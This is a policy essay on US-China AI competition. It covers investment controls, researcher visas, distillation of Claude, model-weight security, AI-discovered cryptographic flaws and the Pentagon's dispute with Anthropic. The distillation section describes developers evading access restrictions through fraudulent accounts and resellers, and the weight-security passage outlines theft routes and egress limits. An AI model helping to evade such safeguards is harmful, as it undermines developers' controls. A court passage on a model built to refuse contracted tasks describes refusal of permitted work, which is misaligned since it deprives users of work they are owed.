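The best count of American investment in Chinese AI covers the years before the restrictions. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, and found that American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals from 2015 to 2021, or 17 percent. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, 37 percent of the total invested in the sample. The 37 percent overstates the American share because it includes money that Chinese and other investors put into the same deals. If Americans supplied half the money in those deals, their share would have been about 18 percent.

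American investment in China fell sharply, mostly before any rule existed. The data company PitchBook put American venture investment in China at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022, a fall of about 70 percent. Biden issued his order in August 2023, and the rule took effect 17 months later. Investors had other reasons to leave. China's government had punished some of its largest technology companies, the Chinese economy was slowing, and interest rates were rising in much of the world. Some investors may also have expected restrictions, but the totals don't show how much that contributed to the fall.

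Inward investment shows a similar pattern. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from roughly $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, and most of the drop came before Congress passed the 2018 reform. China's own limits on sending money abroad were an important cause.

The US Department of the Treasury found about 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology from 2021 to 2023, or 106 a year. According to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), it has received about 100 notifications in the 21 months since January 2025, or about 57 a year. The first figure comes from PitchBook and includes deals that would now be illegal or need no notice, while the second includes only deals that investors reported, so the difference doesn't show that investment halved.

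A better study would compare Chinese start-ups just above and just below the training thresholds, before and after January 2025. If the rule reduced investment, American funding should have fallen more for the start-ups above them. But few start-ups publish their training compute, and the Treasury keeps the notifications confidential. Nobody has shown how much the rule itself reduced investment, or how much it slowed Chinese AI.

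The evidence that investors and companies adapt is clearer. Sequoia Capital, an American venture firm, announced in June 2023 that its Chinese branch would become a separate firm, now called HongShan. The Chinese partners kept the skills and contacts they had built up under the Sequoia name. Chinese developers have also raised money outside the United States. A fund owned by Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, invested in Zhipu AI in 2024, and Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The US Department of the Treasury accepts that investors from other countries may replace American ones, and says that this effect is hard to measure. The restrictions would therefore work better if allies adopted similar ones, but few have.

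### Whether money was ever scarce

The most serious objection to controls on outbound investment is that China has plenty of capital. Its households and companies save a great deal, its government runs large technology funds, and big companies such as Alibaba can pay for their own AI work. DeepSeek, which had no American investors, developed R1 with money from its founder's hedge fund. Chinese developers lacked advanced chips, and more American investment would not have let them buy chips that the US government barred from sale to China.

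Supporters of the controls reply that money was never the main point. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology just as surely as a transfer of technology can. There is some good evidence that investors contribute more than money. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend studied American start-ups after new airline routes shortened the trip between them and their existing investors. The routes made visits easier but were unlikely to affect the start-ups' research in other ways. The start-ups then produced about 3 percent more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

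The effect is real but small. It concerns investors who were already involved and could now visit more often, so it does not measure what a start-up loses when it has no American investor at all. A first-time founder probably gains much more from an experienced investor than a company like Alibaba would. Chinese venture firms have had two decades to learn the business, often from American partners, so American advice is probably worth less than it was in 2005.

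If the real concern is the knowledge investors pass on, a rule should concentrate on investors who join boards, recruit staff and introduce customers. The exemption for listed shares fits that reasoning, since someone who buys a few shares on a stock exchange teaches the company nothing. The proposed ban on all AI investment fits it less well, because the ban would apply whether or not the investor brings any expertise.

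A complete ban would also reduce what the United States knows about Chinese AI start-ups. The Treasury learns from each notification who owns a start-up, what it is building and who its known customers are. An American investor on the board would usually know much more. If every AI deal became illegal, officials would stop receiving notifications of new investments and would have to rely on public sources and spies to learn what Chinese start-ups are doing.

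## Restricting the movement of knowledge, researchers and findings

Know-how can reach a rival through investors, but also through engineers who change jobs, through published papers and, a little at a time, through a model's answers. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but knowledge is harder to control, because its owner may never notice that it has been copied and no court can make people forget what they have learned.

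Rivals can also make the same discoveries themselves, especially once they know that something is possible. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. At best, then, secrecy delays rivals until they make the discovery on their own.

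### Visas, licences and clearances

The US government can refuse entry to foreign researchers. Consulates send visa applications in sensitive fields to Washington for a security check called Visas Mantis. Congress's auditors found that the check took an average of 67 days for science students and scholars in 2003, but about 15 days by late 2004, after officials improved the process. Since 2020, the United States has also barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military technology programmes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began graduate degrees in science and engineering there each year.

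Visa policy has been erratic since then. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September 2025, he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. A large AI company can easily pay that for a researcher it wants, but most universities and start-ups cannot.

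Under deemed-export rules, a company needs a licence to show a foreign employee controlled technology if it would need one to send that technology to the employee's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, and so are published information and research intended for publication. These rules affect chip companies more than AI developers, because the control list covers a good deal of chip technology but little of what people know about training models. In 2024, when BIS added the newest type of transistor to the list, it let companies keep foreign staff who already worked on it, since losing them could have delayed the companies' own projects. (The dispute over what counts as a "release" in the June 2026 order mainly concerned customers.)

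Leopold Aschenbrenner and others want leading AI companies to vet their staff the way weapons laboratories do. For a security clearance, investigators examine a person's finances, travel and foreign contacts. The US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, and in early 2025 a top-secret clearance took about eight months.

A citizens-only rule would exclude many of the people who build American AI. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, and some of these researchers have since become citizens. But when Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven came from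 China, according to The New York Times.

Vetting doesn't catch every spy. Klaus Fuchs passed British security checks, joined the Manhattan Project and gave its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Historians often estimate that this saved Soviet scientists a year or two. Without strict checks, stealing secrets can be easy. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied files about the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes app, converted them to PDFs and uploaded more than a thousand to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

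### China's limits on its own researchers

China also tries to keep AI knowledge from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American officials would detain them. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus from leaving while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

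Travel limits can backfire. Researchers who stay at home learn less from foreign colleagues, and Chinese scientists abroad may decide not to return if they might be unable to leave again. But China depends less on foreign training than it used to. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, examined the careers of about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. Stricter American visas would not have kept most of that team from acquiring their skills.

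### What the China Initiative did

The best evidence of how scientists respond to suspicion comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases and 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the academic cases involved scientists who had not told American funding agencies about money or posts from China. The department ended the programme after critics said it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects.

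Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and the results cannot be compared with earlier ones because nobody had asked the same questions before 2018.

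The researchers also used publication records to track which scientists had moved. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 percent after the programme began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The programme was probably one cause, but Chinese universities were also offering better posts, and the pandemic disrupted many careers.

AI researchers seem to have been more willing to stay. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. High salaries may explain much of this. The study could not count students who decided never to come. Even a few departures can matter. In 1950, American officials accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, of being a communist. They kept him under surveillance for five years and then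 let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can distill American models to learn from the researchers who built them without hiring those researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used another 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The table gives Anthropic's figures up to that point.

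| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it reportedly tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding agents, using tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

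The distillation campaigns adapt quickly. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, the think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

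These counts are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the firms it accuses. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Developers do routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is mostly about permission and the use of false accounts.

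The US government has sided with the American companies. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA call distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy and say it saves them a lot of time and money. They also list American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But some of the listed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, and most of the others came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their list does not show that distillation explains the original R1.

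### How much a copier gains

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for the output of a mid-range model, that would cost $2 million to $6 million, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Lambert's own team used about 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training, so he thinks the data could have meaningfully improved the Chinese companies' models.

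Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. By his method, they total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. But Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1's reasoning into smaller models. A small campaign might therefore teach a model one narrow skill, if the answers are good enough.

In the same experiment, R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability severalfold, but not tenfold. Training compute for frontier models has grown by roughly four to five times a year, so a threefold saving would equal about nine months of that growth.

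Copied answers also help less with reinforcement learning, because the model has to learn from its own attempts, which takes a lot of compute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that developers mostly use copied data to get a model started, and that the big gains in ability come from reinforcement learning. Another developer's model can still help by grading answers. DeepSeek reportedly used Claude this way, and a developer could use such scores to reward its own model's attempts.

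Distillation therefore likely narrows the American lead by months, but it is unlikely to explain why Chinese models are so close. SCSP accepts that benchmarks cannot separate what Chinese engineers achieved themselves from what they copied. A distilled model also need not be worse than the original at everything. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, but *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic 2026) gives the cyber abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

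A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese papers on using distilled models for military and police work. A few months' delay may matter more in such work than in competition between office chatbots.

### Protecting answers and weights

The three agencies want American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers could also harm honest customers. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 99 percent of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 124,500 accounts, about 80 percent of them belonging to honest customers, who might get faulty code without knowing why. Asking for proof of identity would be fairer, although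 Chinese companies already use resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide who they are.

A developer could stop distillation almost completely by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue and customers couldn't use the model. Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their models, and limits on chip sales would do much more. Uren (2026) is similarly pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

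Stolen weights would be worth far more than copied answers, because the thief would get the whole model and could train it further. Weights are also easier to guard, since a developer can keep them on a few machines. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 44 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from those machines at 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about six months, giving security staff much more time to notice it. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

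*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and five levels of protection. Nevo's team thought any company would need years of work and help from security agencies to reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. That level would require measures such as strictly isolated networks, which make it harder to serve customers and to let researchers try out ideas on the model.

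Companies have already given up some openness. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that, in shared offices, OpenAI staff could discuss certain projects only with colleagues cleared for them. This protects secrets, but engineers may waste time on problems their colleagues have already solved. Safety researchers also need wide access, because they cannot study a dangerous behaviour in a model they are not allowed to examine.

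### Secret inventions and papers

American law can make a result secret even if a private person produced it with private money. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor not to disclose an invention if a defence agency considers it dangerous. More than 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. The act affects only people who apply for patents, so it would not stop a mathematician from posting a proof online.

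The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons "restricted data" from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together from interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, because few civilians need to know how to design a warhead but millions of programmers use the methods behind frontier models.

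Cryptography is a closer precedent because, like AI, it has both military and everyday uses. In 1977, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might break arms export law. While it took legal advice, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology delayed mailing copies of its researchers' paper on RSA, a method that later came to protect much of the internet. The next year, the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption devices, one of them designed by the computer scientist George Davida. It lifted both orders after protests.

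The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a way to review papers before publication. In 1981, a study group of academics and government representatives recommended a voluntary system, in which authors could send papers to the NSA and the agency could request but not require changes. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that even voluntary restraints would damage research and make civilian systems less secure. Open research continued, and online banking and shopping came to depend on it.

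Secrecy gave governments long leads in cryptography, as it did for British intelligence with public-key cryptography. By 1974, IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis, which academics published only around 1990. But very few people outside government studied cryptography in the 1970s, while thousands do now and AI can help them.

### The December 2026 discoveries

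At first, Anthropic published what its models found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at finding such weaknesses at the best possible time, because the world was just moving to new "post-quantum" algorithms, designed to resist quantum computers, and researchers could test them thoroughly first.

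On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed further cryptographic discoveries, which affected some systems in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA referred to "a significant threat" in its own notice that day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

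On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. According to Faisal (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies' confirmation did not mention a pause.

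VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had indeed asked for one, and that it was unclear whether every company complied. By this account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA disputed the reports on December 8 and said it wasn't slowing AI.

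Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the theory of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argues that systems earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without that commercial interest hold the same view.

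The discoveries support her second point. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that another team with similar models could do the same. Every rival also learned from the December 2 announcement that there was something to find, although the companies made the search harder by not naming the algorithms. A rival may be only months behind if finding the weaknesses mainly takes a good enough model, but China's shortage of chips could make the lead longer if it takes an enormous amount of compute.

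Goldwasser's argument is less convincing when the concern is theft. A pause could delay a rival that would have stolen an attack but could not have developed it alone, because there would be no finished work to steal. Better security at the companies would reduce the same risk without stopping the research.

How much a delay helps depends on what people need to protect. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca compares how long information must stay secret (*x*) plus how long an organisation needs to change its encryption (*y*) with how long an enemy will take to break the old encryption (*z*). The organisation has a problem if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, because an enemy can record messages now and read them later.

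A bank that needs two and a half years to switch encryption and sends payment codes that expire within minutes has *y* = 2.5 and *x* close to zero. If an enemy could break the old encryption two years from now, the bank would be exposed for six months, and a six-month pause in research might close that gap. A hospital that needs the same time to switch but must keep records secret for ten years has *x* + *y* = 12.5. The pause would hardly help it, but an early warning would let it start switching sooner. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA had called for national security systems to switch faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

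### Lead time against lost talent

As a rough calculation, suppose new rules drive away a tenth of a country's AI researchers. In the simple model that Ajeya Cotra used, where results rise with the square root of labour, the country's progress in algorithms would slow by about 5 percent, or just under two months over three years. If two-thirds of those researchers joined a rival with an equally large workforce, the rival would gain a little over one month. The country's lead would shrink by about three months, so the rules would have to delay the rival by more than that to be worthwhile.

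The calculation treats all researchers as equal, regardless of what they know. One departing engineer who understands how a company trains its best model could save the rival far more than a month, so a rule that stopped that engineer from passing on the method could be very valuable. Narrow restrictions on the few people who handle weights and unpublished training methods are therefore easier to justify than broad ones on everyone from a particular country. Broad restrictions also do little to stop distillation, which a company can do from an office in Hangzhou.

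Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. DeepSeek published its methods for saving memory and for reinforcement learning, and American developers could use them for free. If Chinese companies responded to American secrecy by publishing less, the United States would lose some of this research and much of what it knows about China's progress.

The harm to safety is harder to estimate. Governments might try to share safety research while keeping research on abilities secret, but the two overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT popular. Still, a country that expects a rival to build similar systems a few months later has good reason to help that rival control them. In the early 1960s, American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about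 electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans too.

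## State control over the companies that build AI

American officials wanted electronic locks on their own nuclear weapons so that an officer in charge of one couldn't fire it without the president's permission. A government that thinks its survival could depend on AI will want similar assurance about the companies that build it. Richards and Arrington (2026) write in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that people already regard advanced AI as a strategic national asset and no longer as commercial software.

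The survival claim alone does not show that the state should control these companies. Three more things would have to be true:

- A company can endanger the state by misusing its AI, withholding it or letting a rival steal it.
- Contracts and ordinary regulation cannot prevent this.
- Government control would make the country safer, even after counting the costs to innovation and liberty.

The first is plausible for any critical supplier. The second is less obvious, since private companies have built American missiles and fighter aircraft for decades. But those companies depend on the Pentagon for much of their income, while frontier AI developers earn most of theirs from other customers and can more easily refuse a military contract. People disagree most about the third.

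Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028, because he could not imagine it leaving superintelligence to a start-up.

### From customer to owner

A government can get involved at six levels, each giving it more power than the one before.

| Level | What the US government gains | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Use of a model on agreed terms | Ordinary procurement law |
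| Voluntary testing | Early knowledge of what a model can do | The developer's consent, as under Executive Order 14409 |
| Embedded officials | Continuous knowledge of what happens inside a company | No law for AI, though banking and nuclear law provide models |
| Compulsory priority | First claim on a company's products | Defense Production Act |
| Ownership | Votes, board seats or a veto over some decisions | A negotiated deal, or an act of Congress and fair payment |
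| State-run project | Control over what to build and who may use it | Funding and probably new powers from Congress |

**Embedded officials.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at American nuclear power plants to watch the work and report problems, but they don't run the plants. An inspector at Anthropic might have told officials how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was before the government restricted the model in June 2026. But inspectors can become too close to the company they watch, or pass its secrets to officials who want to use them against it.

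**Compulsory priority.** Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can make companies fill defence orders before other orders. If the Pentagon needed to use 20,000 chips in a cloud company's data centre for a week, the company might have to make its commercial customers wait. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

It is much less clear that the act can force a company to change what it sells. The regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms, or if the supplier does not supply the item. A developer could argue that a model without its usual limits is a different product. The government could answer that only the contract differs, but that answer would not work if the developer had to retrain the model to remove a refusal.

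**Ownership.** In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paid for mostly with grants it had already promised the company. It agreed not to take a board seat. A few months earlier, it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which can give it more control than a 10 percent stake would, because the president can veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

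Taking over an unwilling company is harder. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair payment, and leading AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that paid would own the data centres and model weights, but it could not stop the researchers from resigning.

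### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give AI equipment the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. A data centre could then get an electrical transformer before a factory that had ordered one earlier. The companies would have remained privately owned. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had given no evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

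In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris argue that the United States has no real lead to protect until it secures its AI companies, because China can steal what they discover. The Harrises run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and former government hackers.

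Their evidence comes largely from insiders. In an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, some insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Others said executives had dismissed calls for better security. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders knew about the danger but thought losing the race would hurt them more than a mild punishment for poor security.

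The Harrises also warn that American data centres contain Chinese components that someone could have altered for spying or sabotage, and that replacing the suppliers would take years. They therefore want a new data centre with security built in from the start. In the scenario that worries them most, China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, secretly sabotages the company's remaining work and has Chinese developers finish building superintelligence.

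Public spying cases support the general concern, but outsiders cannot check claims from anonymous sources in a partly redacted report. If Chinese developers regularly received stolen weights, they would have had less reason to copy Claude's answers through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. But Chinese intelligence might be keeping stolen models to itself, or the developers may have needed newer models than the stolen ones. The Harrises accept that most American developers have improved their security somewhat, though not enough to stop China.

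A government project might not be secure either. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A single national project would also put the most valuable secrets in one place. Governments could require stronger locks, isolated networks and better vetting at private companies without taking them over. The Harrises themselves recommend steps that don't depend on a full project.

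The security measures are easier to defend than the rest of the plan. The Harrises also want the project to disrupt similar projects in rival countries, using new AI abilities as they become available. If China knew this, it would have a strong reason to attack the American project first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious conflict so far began over the terms of a government purchase. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Department of War had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans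 or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. For example, American agencies can buy people's location data from commercial brokers. AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles, even if each purchase was legal.

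The government argued that elected leaders should decide how to fight wars, within the law. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company for permission when they needed one. In a fast-moving attack, that could take too long. A government lawyer later told an appeals court that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

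On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to let the department use Claude for any lawful purpose. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that national security depended on the company.

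Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to switch. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even ones unrelated to its military work. The formal label followed on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

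Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
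| Decision | August 27, for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, for the government, 2–1 |
| View of the risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Reasonable fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design |
| Whether hostile intent matters | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. Its two limits existed only in the contract, and it could not detect a breach of them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic, though the department could still choose another supplier.

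The appeals court in Washington gave the government more deference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and covered by its contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under this reading, a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now make a company a supply-chain risk.

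The majority's concern has some basis. Developers train each new model to refuse certain requests, and testers could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations. But the same is true of every developer, including those the Pentagon still uses. This is a good reason to test each new model and keep a second supplier ready, but a weaker reason to exclude a single company that had stated its limits openly.

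On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the government can keep Claude out of Pentagon systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

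The department had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August. So many systems relied on Claude that the removal was delayed, but the department had stopped using it by early October, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, said that the change had no operational impact and that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir's military platform had included Claude, and the company profits from letting customers switch models, so Sankar had reason to call the change easy. If he is right, Anthropic never had much power to veto what the department did with AI.

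### The June 2026 directive

The government had already begun to reduce its dependence on any one developer. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. In June, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. The memorandum also creates a reserve of outside AI experts and requires a new policy on autonomous weapons.

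Agencies must also ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, weaken or change an AI system that American forces depend on. This rule addresses the fear of sabotage more precisely than the supply-chain label does, because it applies to every supplier and limits what a company can do, whatever officials think of its opinions. Officials are also less tempted to compel any one company when they have several suppliers.

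The directive does less to address Anthropic's concerns. The White House promises that agencies will never use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people". But this promise would not stop the legal surveillance that Anthropic was worried about, such as analysing data that agencies have bought.

### How China directs its developers

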